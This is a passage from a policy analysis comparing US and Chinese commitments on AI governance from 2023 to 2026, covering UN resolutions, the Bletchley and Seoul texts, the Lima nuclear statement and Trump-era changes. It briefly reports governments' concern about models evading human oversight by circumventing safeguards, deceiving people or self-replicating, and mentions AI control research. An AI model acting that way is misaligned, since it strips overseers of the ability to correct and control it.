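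China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its "positive role". At the same press conference, held the day the Assembly adopted the new resolution, he attacked a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. The new resolution, which the United States co-sponsored, calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Fu said that Washington's actions did not foster an inclusive environment, a complaint about trade rather than safety.

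Fu also said China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI. The United States had not agreed to that. In the adopted text, the Assembly supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation, a much older and less contentious idea. American diplomats could therefore co-sponsor the resolution without accepting the UN as the forum for AI rules.

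### Geneva and Seoul, May 2024

Outside these conferences, the two governments held one formal meeting on AI. Biden and Xi agreed to it at Woodside, California, in November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley. According to the White House, the presidents affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems through talks between their governments. They did not announce a ban on AI in the control of nuclear weapons, although some newspapers had predicted before the summit that they would.

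The talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, led the Chinese side. They issued no joint statement and announced no agreement. Each government published its own account of the meeting, and both called the discussion constructive. In its account, the United States said that the two sides had explained their approaches to AI safety and that it had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese account included a complaint about American restrictions on Chinese technology. No second round took place before Biden left office.

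The Geneva talks therefore produced no wording that anyone could use later. They still set a precedent, because by holding them both governments accepted AI risk as a proper subject for official talks with each other, despite their dispute over chips.

A week later, South Korea and Britain held the successor to the Bletchley summit in Seoul. In an online session on May 21, the leaders of Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration. China was not among them. The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals and supported creating national AI safety institutes. An attached statement of intent on safety science led to an international network of these institutes later that year. The Seoul Declaration builds on the Bletchley Declaration but does not repeat its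 sentence on control.

The ministers who met in person the next day went much further. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, they recognized that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", whether by getting around its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission. They also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and to have proposals ready before the next summit.

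The Seoul ministers' statement contains the fullest description of control risk in any of the 2023 and 2024 texts. At Bletchley, the governments had mentioned "issues of control" without describing them. In Seoul, the ministers described particular behaviors that a laboratory can test for. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union endorsed the statement, including the United States, India and Saudi Arabia. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not endorse the statement. A Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined a separate set of safety promises by developers in Seoul, but these did not commit the Chinese government. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, China endorsed the final statement and the United States refused.

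### Military AI and the Global Digital Compact, September 2024

South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit in Seoul on September 9 and 10, 2024, which produced a "Blueprint for Action". According to Digital Watch's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, the blueprint builds on the call to action from The Hague and is more specific. In it, the governments declared that responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred to machines", and that appropriate human involvement must include measures on human judgment and control over the use of force. News reports from the summit also described a clause on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a subject Washington had dropped from its own declaration a year earlier.

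*Full statement* (2024), published by the Korean news site The Readable, put the number of supporting countries on the day at 61, including the United States. China had endorsed the call to action in 2023 and sent a representative to Seoul, but it and about thirty other governments that attended did not endorse the blueprint. Beijing did not explain its decision in detail. It may have objected to the more definite wording, or preferred to deal with military AI at the UN, as it had recommended in The Hague. Fu had told reporters in July that China broadly supported a plan by some countries for a General Assembly resolution on the subject.

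Twelve days after the Seoul summit, the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future and its annex, the Global Digital Compact, without a vote. Russia had proposed an amendment on interference in states' internal affairs, but the Assembly voted by a large majority not to consider it. Neither the United States nor China objected to the package, so both were part of the consensus. That is weaker evidence of support than their co-sponsorship of the earlier resolutions, especially since the package covered subjects ranging from internet access to Security Council reform.

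The compact favored an approach to new technologies that puts people first, "with effective human oversight", but did not mention AI systems escaping control. It called for two new UN bodies, an international scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on AI governance, and left the details to later negotiations. This made it one of the few texts endorsed by both Washington and Beijing that called for something definite, though the duty to create the two bodies fell on the UN membership as a whole.

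### The Lima statement, November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on November 16, 2024, in Lima, during a summit of Pacific economies. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also spoke of addressing the risks of AI systems, improving AI safety, and developing military AI prudently and responsibly. They issued no joint document. Each government published its own readout, and the two matched on this subject.

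In May, Paul Dean, a State Department official, had publicly invited China and Russia to match the promise made by the United States, Britain and France. China did so in Lima, joining Washington in a statement on AI and nuclear weapons for the first time. Russia has not made a similar promise with the United States.

The Lima formula is narrower than that of the three Western powers, which covered every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. A system used to detect incoming missiles from radar signals and warn commanders helps inform that decision, so the Western formula would require people to stay involved in that step too. Biden and Xi referred only to the decision itself. A government could let AI produce the warning, estimate its reliability and recommend a response, and still claim to comply with the Lima statement because a person gave the order. How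 much control that person would really have is debatable, particularly with only minutes to decide.

The statement also committed neither side to do anything new. It set up no working group and no way to check compliance, and both governments said that people already made these decisions. It mattered politically because the presidents of two nuclear powers that had trouble discussing their arsenals at all had agreed on one sentence. According to the White House, the two leaders were also building on the Geneva dialogue and on their co-sponsorship of each other's UN resolutions, so the shared texts of 2024 had begun to refer to one another before Biden left office. The Lima statement is the natural comparison for what Trump and Xi agreed in 2026.

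### The texts side by side

The table lists the six texts that both governments joined and then the four that only the United States joined. It omits the Geneva talks because they produced no common text.

| Text | United States | China | What it contains on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action (February 2023) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Human responsibility and oversight in military use; no control risk |
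| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Control risk: "unintended issues of control" |
| General Assembly resolution 78/265 (March 2024) | Led the drafting | Co-sponsored | Human oversight of automated decisions; no control risk |
| General Assembly resolution 78/311 (July 2024) | Co-sponsored | Led the drafting | Nothing |
| Global Digital Compact (September 2024) | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus | "Effective human oversight"; no control risk |
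| Lima statement (November 2024) | Affirmed by Biden | Affirmed by Xi | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US-led declaration on military AI (November 2023) | Led the drafting | Did not join | Human chain of command; ability to deactivate military systems that misbehave |
| Seoul Declaration (May 2024) | Endorsed | Did not join | No control risk |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (May 2024) | Endorsed | Did not join | Control risk in detail: models that evade human oversight |
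| REAIM Blueprint for Action (September 2024) | Endorsed | Did not join | Human judgment and control over the use of force |

The Bletchley Declaration is the only text in which both governments named the risk that people could not control AI. A later negotiator could quote only two short passages on the subject to both of them, along with the neighboring sentence on catastrophic harm. If the United States disowned the declaration, or China stopped citing it, they would have no other agreed wording on this risk. Washington can still use the Seoul ministers' more exact language in talks with its allies, and that language can serve as a model for a new draft, but China could treat it as a new proposal.

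Human control has somewhat more support, because it appears in both the REAIM call to action and the Lima statement. The Lima wording is much more valuable because it is specific and the two presidents chose it themselves, whereas the REAIM text was a general statement that dozens of governments joined at a conference. Even so, the Lima wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments have not agreed in any shared text that a person must approve an ordinary military strike.

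The United States also promised less in the texts it shared with China than in the others. Its promises to publish information about what it was doing and to help set thresholds for dangerous models appear only in the declaration on military AI and the Seoul Ministerial Statement, neither of which China joined. The promises in the shared texts were to cooperate, exchange experience and keep talking. This may well be why both governments could accept them. It also meant that when Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration could change American policy while breaking very little in the shared texts.

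## The US change of policy from January to July 2025

Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025. Over the next six months his administration revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, refused to sign the statement from an international AI summit in Paris, renamed the government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), and published a national plan for AI. Only the refusal in Paris directly concerned an international text, and that text was new. The other acts changed the instructions American officials followed on AI policy and the institutions they worked through, so they could affect the 2023 and 2024 commitments only indirectly.

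### The January orders

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI, on October 30, 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Its best-known provision required companies training the largest models, those using more than 10^26 computing operations, to tell the government about their plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. The order also told the secretary of state to lead efforts toward an international framework for managing AI risks.

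Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which canceled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. He explained the revocations by criticizing Biden's policies on diversity, immigration and climate, and gave no reason related to AI.

Three days later, Trump issued a replacement. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) makes it American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told his advisers to review everything officials had done under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. He also asked for an AI action plan within 180 days. In a December 2025 order, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he credited Executive Order 14179 with ending "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze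 this industry". Formally, his order of three days earlier had already ended it, as he reported to Congress in March 2025 in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

Neither January order mentions the Bletchley Declaration, the UN resolutions or any other international text on AI, so neither expressly withdraws from one. The new instructions also do not appear to have stopped officials from keeping any earlier promise. Biden's order predated the Bletchley Declaration and did not implement it. Its reporting rule was one American method of monitoring frontier models. The governments at Bletchley let each country choose its own methods and only encouraged developers to be open about dangerous capabilities. Once the rule was gone, that openness was voluntary again, as it was under the declaration.

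The loss of the instruction to the secretary of state mattered more. American diplomats could go on discussing AI risk with other governments, as they had promised at Bletchley, without an executive order. But they no longer had a written instruction from the president to do so, and the new policy of dominance gave them little encouragement. A country can seek dominance and still cooperate, though. Biden's officials also wanted the United States to lead in AI, and they restricted sales of advanced chips to China in the same years that they endorsed texts on AI alongside it.

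Some of what the UN resolutions encouraged survived in domestic rules. The second January order gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda on how federal agencies buy and use AI. The office issued the replacements in April 2025. It cut much from the originals, but agencies that use AI for "high-impact" decisions, such as those on benefits or medical care, must still test a system before using it, have people who can oversee it and step in, and offer a way to appeal. The General Assembly had encouraged much the same measures in resolution 78/265. The budget office didn't cite the resolution and probably wasn't thinking of it.

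The change of policy also put at risk a US rule that supported the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. On his first day, Trump ordered his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. One of them, from October 2024, concerned AI. The framework issued with it forbade agencies to remove people from actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on the use of nuclear weapons, which is a wider rule than the one Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima a few weeks later. Trump's order didn't itself rescind any of the memoranda. Congress had also written the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions into the annual defense act in December 2024, and a president cannot revoke a statute.

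### The refusal to sign in Paris

France held the third summit in the Bletchley series on February 10 and 11, 2025, with India as co-host. It was called the AI Action Summit, without the word "safety" that had been in the title before. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, compared with about 100 at Bletchley. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to attract investment and announced commitments of more than €109 billion. Researchers discussed loss of human control over AI mainly at side events.

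The United States and Britain did not sign the summit's short statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs that did, including China. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that EU officials treated the statement as an "NBI", or non-binding instrument, and described the summit as following from those at Bletchley and Seoul.

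The signatories wanted to widen access to AI, limit its environmental costs and study its effects on jobs. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. They promised further work on transparency and on the risks AI poses to reliable information, but did not repeat anything from the Bletchley Declaration about control or catastrophic harm. They were more definite about the UN, acknowledging the General Assembly's resolutions on AI and reaffirming the plan in the Global Digital Compact for a scientific panel and a global dialogue. China therefore renewed some of its UN promises in Paris but only commended the Bletchley summit.

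The Paris statement also contains no thresholds for when a model's risks would become severe, although in Seoul the ministers of 27 countries had intended to have proposals for them ready before the summit. The new American administration deserves only a small part of the blame, since it was three weeks old and France had set the agenda.

Washington never gave official reasons for its refusal. The Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, reported that it "declined to set out its reasons". CSIS reported that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Other journalists looked for the reasons in Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025), for instance, draws the American "reservations" from his remarks on regulation and ideological bias. Vance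 didn't mention the statement, so this is an inference, although a reasonable one.

Vance's speech is the fullest account of the new policy from these first weeks. According to the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), he said early on that his subject would be opportunity. He remarked that an earlier conference had safety in its title, which is the closest he came to mentioning Bletchley. He told the audience that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and that governments should be suspicious when large established companies ask for safety rules, because such rules may mostly protect those companies from competitors. He also attacked the EU's laws on online content and privacy.

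Toward the end of his speech, Vance said his argument did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", and added that "focus matters". He wanted other countries as partners and said international rules should foster AI rather than strangle it. These remarks do not contradict the wording of the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, but they do conflict with the purpose of the Bletchley summit, which Britain called to focus leaders on the dangers of frontier AI.

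Vance was harsher about China, though he didn't name it. He said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and propaganda, and that "partnering with such regimes, it never pays off in the long-term". He was warning other countries against buying cheap subsidized technology such as cameras and 5G equipment. Taken literally, his words would also rule out shared texts with Beijing, but he didn't discuss talks between governments on AI risk, and Trump later held such talks with Xi.

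The British government explained its refusal to sign more fully. *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a BBC report, quoted a government spokesperson as saying that Britain "agreed with much of" the text. Five months later, a minister repeated the government's position in a letter to a member of the House of Lords who had asked about it (Twycross, 2025). The government thought the text offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Others suspected that Britain was simply following the United States, which the prime minister's office denied.

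### Whether the refusal was a rejection of Bletchley

A critic could still argue that the United States made clear in Paris that it rejected the earlier texts, even though it did not formally withdraw from them. The Paris summit was the third in a series, and the other governments praised the first two in its statement. The American vice president refused to join them after mocking AI safety, the subject of the first summit.

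Refusing to sign the Paris text doesn't by itself prove that the United States rejected the Bletchley Declaration. Britain, which had convened the Bletchley summit, also refused to sign. It wanted more about security in the text, which was one of Bletchley's main subjects, and hardly anyone concluded that it had renounced its own declaration. The case that the United States rejected Bletchley therefore has to rest on Vance's speech and the administration's other acts.

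China's record in 2024 also suggests that refusing to endorse a new text does not withdraw a country from earlier ones. China declined to endorse the ministerial statement in Seoul six months after it had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. In September it did not join the second declaration on military AI, although it had joined the first. American officials did not argue that China had thereby withdrawn from the earlier texts, and it would be inconsistent to treat only American refusals as withdrawals.

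The Paris statement did not include the Bletchley passages on "unintended issues of control" and on catastrophic harm. The United States therefore neither accepted nor rejected those passages when it refused to sign, and China did not reaffirm them by signing.

The objection is stronger for other parts of the older texts. If CSIS was right about the American complaints, they would also apply to passages that Washington had accepted under Biden. The Bletchley Declaration includes passages on fairness, bias and an inclusive global dialogue, and the American-drafted resolution 78/265 is largely about development and closing digital divides. Trump's officials probably wouldn't have agreed to those passages in February 2025. The passages had therefore lost some of their value as wording agreed between the United States and other countries, even though the administration hadn't withdrawn from either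 text.

The refusal in Paris also gave the other Bletchley governments less reason to expect much American help with the cooperation they had all promised. But in June 2025, at the G7 summit in Canada, the United States joined the other six members in a statement that favored secure, responsible and trustworthy AI and the use of AI for economic growth. The administration was evidently still willing to endorse an international statement on AI alongside allies if the emphasis suited it.

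### From AISI to CAISI

Vice President Kamala Harris had announced the US AI Safety Institute in London on November 1, 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The institute had no regulatory power and tested models with the consent of the companies that made them. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their new models before and after release.

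According to CSIS, rumors that the US AI Safety Institute would be renamed circulated at the Paris summit. Britain renamed its own institute first, changing the UK AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute days after the summit. On June 3, 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "For far too long," Lutnick said, "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". It isn't clear which standards he meant, since the institute had published only voluntary guidance.

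The department then listed six tasks for the renamed center. The table compares them with the former institute's 2024 description of its mission and with the duties Biden gave it in his national security memorandum that October.

| | AISI, 2023 to January 2025 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work with companies | Main government contact for voluntary testing of models before and after release | "Industry's primary point of contact" for testing and joint research |
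| Dangers to test for | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, harmful autonomous behavior, and AI that automates the development of other dangerous models | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Wider mission | Risks to national security, public safety and individual rights | National security, and American innovation and competitiveness |
| Foreign models | Not a main task | Capabilities, adoption, hidden vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' systems |
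| Guidance | Voluntary guidelines on AI safety, including on misuse of powerful models | Voluntary standards and guidelines, mostly on security |
| International work | First chair of the network of AI safety institutes | Opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad; American "dominance" of international standards |

Much of the testing continued. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The group wanted the institute to survive and so had reason to describe the change favorably, but later events support its description. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both described security tests that CAISI and the British institute had carried out on their systems. CAISI therefore kept the United States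 roughly in line with its commitments on cybersecurity and biotechnology, the two subjects that most worried the Bletchley governments.

The clearest loss concerns control risk. Biden had told the institute to test whether models could carry out malicious behavior autonomously, and the ministers in Seoul had written about models that evade human oversight. The Commerce Department mentions neither human oversight nor control in its six tasks. It does refer to "covert, malicious behavior" in foreign adversaries' systems, but the concern there is hidden functions that someone might have put in on purpose, not an AI escaping its own developers' control. The words "such as" mean that the list of risks was not complete, so CAISI was free to study control. But the word "demonstrable" could discourage work on dangers that had not yet appeared, and in mid-2025 many officials considered loss of control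 one of them.

CAISI's international task also differed considerably in spirit from the plan announced at Seoul in May 2024, when the United States and its partners said they would bring their institutes together to share research and make their testing methods compatible. The Commerce Department instructed the center to represent American interests against foreign regulation. It did not withdraw CAISI from the network that had resulted from Seoul, or mention the network. The instruction did not contradict the Seoul texts outright, because CAISI could follow it and still compare test results with the British, but it put cooperation well below commercial interests. None of this directly affected the texts shared with China, which had never joined the network.

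### The AI Action Plan

*America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered in January, appeared on July 23, 2025. Its signatories were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his special adviser on AI; and Marco Rubio, then both secretary of state and acting national security adviser. According to the plan, the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

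Domestically, the plan mostly opposed regulation. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) summarized its position for clients as "regulation must not stifle innovation". In the full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the three officials complained that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". They also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk management framework. That instruction conflicts with two of the earlier texts. General Assembly resolution 78/265 had listed discrimination and false information among the dangers of AI, and the governments at Bletchley had named disinformation as an area of particular concern. NIST's framework is voluntary domestic guidance, so the change broke no promise, but the administration no longer wanted to treat those subjects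 as AI risks.

Under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", America's AI Action Plan named the UN, the G7, the G20 and several other organizations that had proposed rules or strategies for AI. The plan supported cooperation among like-minded countries, but said too many of these organizations' efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct with a cultural agenda foreign to American values. It also said Chinese companies had tried to shape some of the standards, particularly on facial recognition and surveillance. This is the most direct criticism of international AI governance in any of the acts from these months. Because the plan named the UN, the criticism presumably covers at least some of the work that followed from the Global Digital Compact.

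Under the plan, the United States would stay in these organizations and use its position to press for approaches that favor innovation and resist authoritarian influence, as GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reported. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI* called the attention to China's role in these bodies "good and welcome", but found the plan's tone toward partner countries somewhat antagonistic. The officials did not propose withdrawing from any existing declaration or resolution. They also proposed no talks with Beijing on AI risk, and did not mention the Geneva meeting or the Lima statement.

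The officials who made this criticism also warned that the most powerful AI systems might soon create new national security risks, in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CAISI was to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for these risks, and federal agencies were to recruit leading AI researchers so that the government could keep up with the field. The officials also wanted federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, since AI might help someone design a dangerous pathogen but would not produce one by itself.

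America's AI Action Plan comes closest to the Bletchley Declaration in its section on innovation, which describes nearly the same problem. The plan states that "Today, the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which can make it "hard to predict the behavior of any specific AI system".

At Bletchley, governments saw unpredictability as a reason to fear serious harm to the public, but Trump's officials saw it mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defense and other fields "where lives are at stake", since an army can't rely on a system it can't predict. The officials therefore wanted the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to start a program with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), adversarial robustness (making a model harder to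 trick) and "AI control systems". They didn't define the last term, but researchers generally use "AI control" for methods that would prevent a model from doing serious harm even if it were trying to. If the officials meant it in this sense, the program would address the same danger that Lutnick's department had left out in June.

Seven weeks after AISI was renamed, three senior officials signed the AI Action Plan, which supported research on AI control. The plan continued a good part of the substance of the Bletchley Declaration as domestic policy. It did not reaffirm the declaration, because it was addressed to American agencies and made no commitments to other governments. A diplomat who wanted the administration to accept the Bletchley wording on unpredictable models could still point out that the secretary of state had signed something very similar.

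The officials wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, and mentioned neither the American-led declaration of 2023 on military AI nor the two texts from the REAIM summits. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", remained in effect in July 2025. The declaration had drawn heavily on existing Pentagon policy, so the armed forces could go on following much of it even if the White House ignored it.

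### What the administration disowned by name

The two January orders, Vance's speech, the Commerce Department's statement and the Action Plan do not mention the Bletchley Declaration, resolution 78/265 or the Lima statement by name, and no sentence in them disowns any of the three. The administration was more explicit in other fields. On the day Trump renounced the OECD tax deal, he also ordered the United States to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement and from any "similar commitment" under the UN's climate convention. That phrase is broad enough to cover political pledges as well as treaties, and the administration could easily have written a version of it for AI.

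In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of US membership in international organizations and of all treaties to which the United States was a party. The order did not list political declarations such as the Bletchley Declaration for review. They may have stayed in place because nobody objected to them or even thought about them.

The administration's rejection of the UN's development goals indirectly affected one of the AI texts. On March 4, 2025, an American diplomat told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects and denounces" the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, the non-binding 2015 resolution that contains the goals, and would no longer reaffirm them as a matter of course. Resolution 78/265, on AI, has "for sustainable development" in its full title, and American diplomats had drafted it partly to speed up progress toward the same goals. This was the closest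 the administration came in these months to contradicting a 2024 text, because it rejected the purpose that most of the resolution's co-sponsors cared about. The United States could still use the resolution's passages on testing AI systems before release, which do not depend on the development goals.

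## US and Chinese positions on international AI texts after July 2025

In the year after the AI Action Plan, the United States voted against the UN's new scientific panel on AI and declined to back an international report on AI safety that began at the Bletchley summit. It also endorsed a general declaration on AI alongside China and stayed in a network of government institutes that test AI models. China supported the UN panel and took part in the report. Neither government endorsed a new declaration on military AI, and neither is known to have withdrawn from any text it endorsed in 2023 or 2024.

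### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

On August 26, 2025, the UN General Assembly set up the two bodies that governments had called for in the Global Digital Compact a year earlier. Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out how both work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, at most two from any one country, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Their annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe a danger but not tell governments how to respond. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and others. Neither body makes rules, though the chairs of the Dialogue's 2027 session are to seek "common understandings" among governments on priority areas.

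The resolution covers only non-military AI. Governments put "robust human oversight" on the Dialogue's agenda, but did not mention the danger of losing control of AI systems. They also recalled resolutions 78/265 and 78/311, the American and Chinese texts of 2024. In UN drafting, "recalling" a resolution is weaker than "reaffirming" it, because a government can recall a text without repeating its promises.

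According to its voting record, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, so the United States was part of the consensus seven months into Trump's term. American diplomats could easily have objected, since at the same meeting they demanded a vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, a summary of the meeting, records no American statement on the AI resolution, even though one of the Dialogue's purposes is to help achieve the UN's development goals, which the United States had denounced in March. This suggests that in August 2025 the United States was at least willing to tolerate the new bodies and a reference to the 2024 resolutions.

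Four weeks later the administration was much more hostile. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a Security Council debate on AI that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", NBC News reported in *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, he also called existential risk, the possibility that AI might destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, an "ideological fixation". The Stimson Center, a Washington research group, noted a change in tone from earlier American statements.

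American diplomats repeated the position on October 27 in the General Assembly's committee on disarmament. In the US government's *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), they called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive" and said the United States was ready to work with other countries to foster innovation.

Little of this contradicts what the United States had endorsed earlier. None of the 2023 and 2024 texts gave an international body control over AI, so Kratsios was rejecting something Biden had never accepted. His remark about existential risk is harder to reconcile with the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic" harm. The two positions are not strictly incompatible, since a catastrophe need not threaten all of humanity, but an official who believed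 the Bletchley sentence would be unlikely to make such a remark.

The United States went further on February 12, 2026, when the Assembly met to appoint the panel's 40 members. The American delegate asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states voted in favor, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Newsday reported that China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favor.

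In February, the American delegate registered a "strong objection" to the establishment of the panel "as currently constituted", although the Assembly was considering only the list of names for it. She called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The United States had not objected when the Assembly established the panel in August, so its position had changed in less than six months.

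This vote is the clearest conflict between American conduct and a text from 2024, because the United States had accepted both bodies in the Global Digital Compact. It is good evidence that Washington no longer supports creating them, but not that it has dropped the rest of the compact or resolution 78/265, which created no new body. The delegate objected to the UN's role and to regulation, but did not dispute that AI has risks. Her vote also had no practical effect on American participation in the panel, which includes two experts from the United States and two from China (IISD, 2026).

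The Global Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) gives the best account of it. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Sending a fairly junior official to give a speech of this kind doesn't amount to support, but the administration did choose to take part in a body it had called an overreach rather than boycott it.

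The scientific panel presented its first report at the session. Its co-chairs were Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned for years about AI risk, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that AI agents were quickly becoming able to do longer software tasks, while reliable ways of controlling them lagged behind. This finding is closer to the Bletchley concern about control than anything in the General Assembly's 2024 resolutions on AI. But the scientists wrote on their own behalf, and no government has accepted their wording.

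The consultations before the session, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, also help explain why governments wrote so little about control in UN texts. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

The next session is due in New York in May 2027. The Assembly will then review the Global Digital Compact and may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue, which would give the United States another chance to vote against them. China is also preparing its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, a year after China proposed it, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set it up.

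### Military AI at A Coruña

A week before the vote on the UN panel, Spain hosted the third REAIM summit on military AI, in A Coruña on February 4 and 5, 2026. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 countries that have endorsed the summit's outcome, "Pathways to Action", but not the United States or China. The United States had endorsed both earlier REAIM texts, and China had endorsed the first. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, observed that this was the first REAIM document that neither country supported.

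The governments that did endorse REAIM (2026) wrote more about control than those that had joined the 2023 call to action. They listed "loss of control" among the risks of military AI, along with miscalculation, bias and escalation. They did not define it, so it could mean a commander losing control of a drone or something closer to the Bletchley concern. But they also warned that AI might advance faster than the methods for checking it, and mentioned artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that would respectively match and far exceed people at most mental work. They wrote that software that helps officers make decisions should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement".

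The endorsing governments "invite" states, companies and researchers to test systems, train personnel, keep records and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis, much of it "where appropriate" or "where feasible". A government could endorse this and change almost nothing, so fear of heavy obligations is probably not why others stayed out.

Another possible reason was tension between the United States and its European allies, which delegates told Reuters had made some countries hesitate to sign joint texts, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). American diplomats had also told the UN in October that their country continued to "set the global gold standard for responsible military use of AI". The phrase "responsible military use of AI" is close to the title of the declaration that the United States had launched in 2023, which the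 diplomats did not mention. The administration apparently still wanted credit for responsible use but saw little need for a European-hosted summit to define it.

China's refusal to endorse the A Coruña document is harder to explain than its refusal at the 2024 summit. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, attributes the earlier refusal mainly to a clause on human involvement in decisions about nuclear weapons. In Lima two months after that summit, Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so Beijing may have objected to the clause's wording or to making the promise in a large multilateral text. The A Coruña document has no clause on nuclear weapons, so a more likely reason for the later refusal is Beijing's long-standing preference for discussing military AI at the UN.

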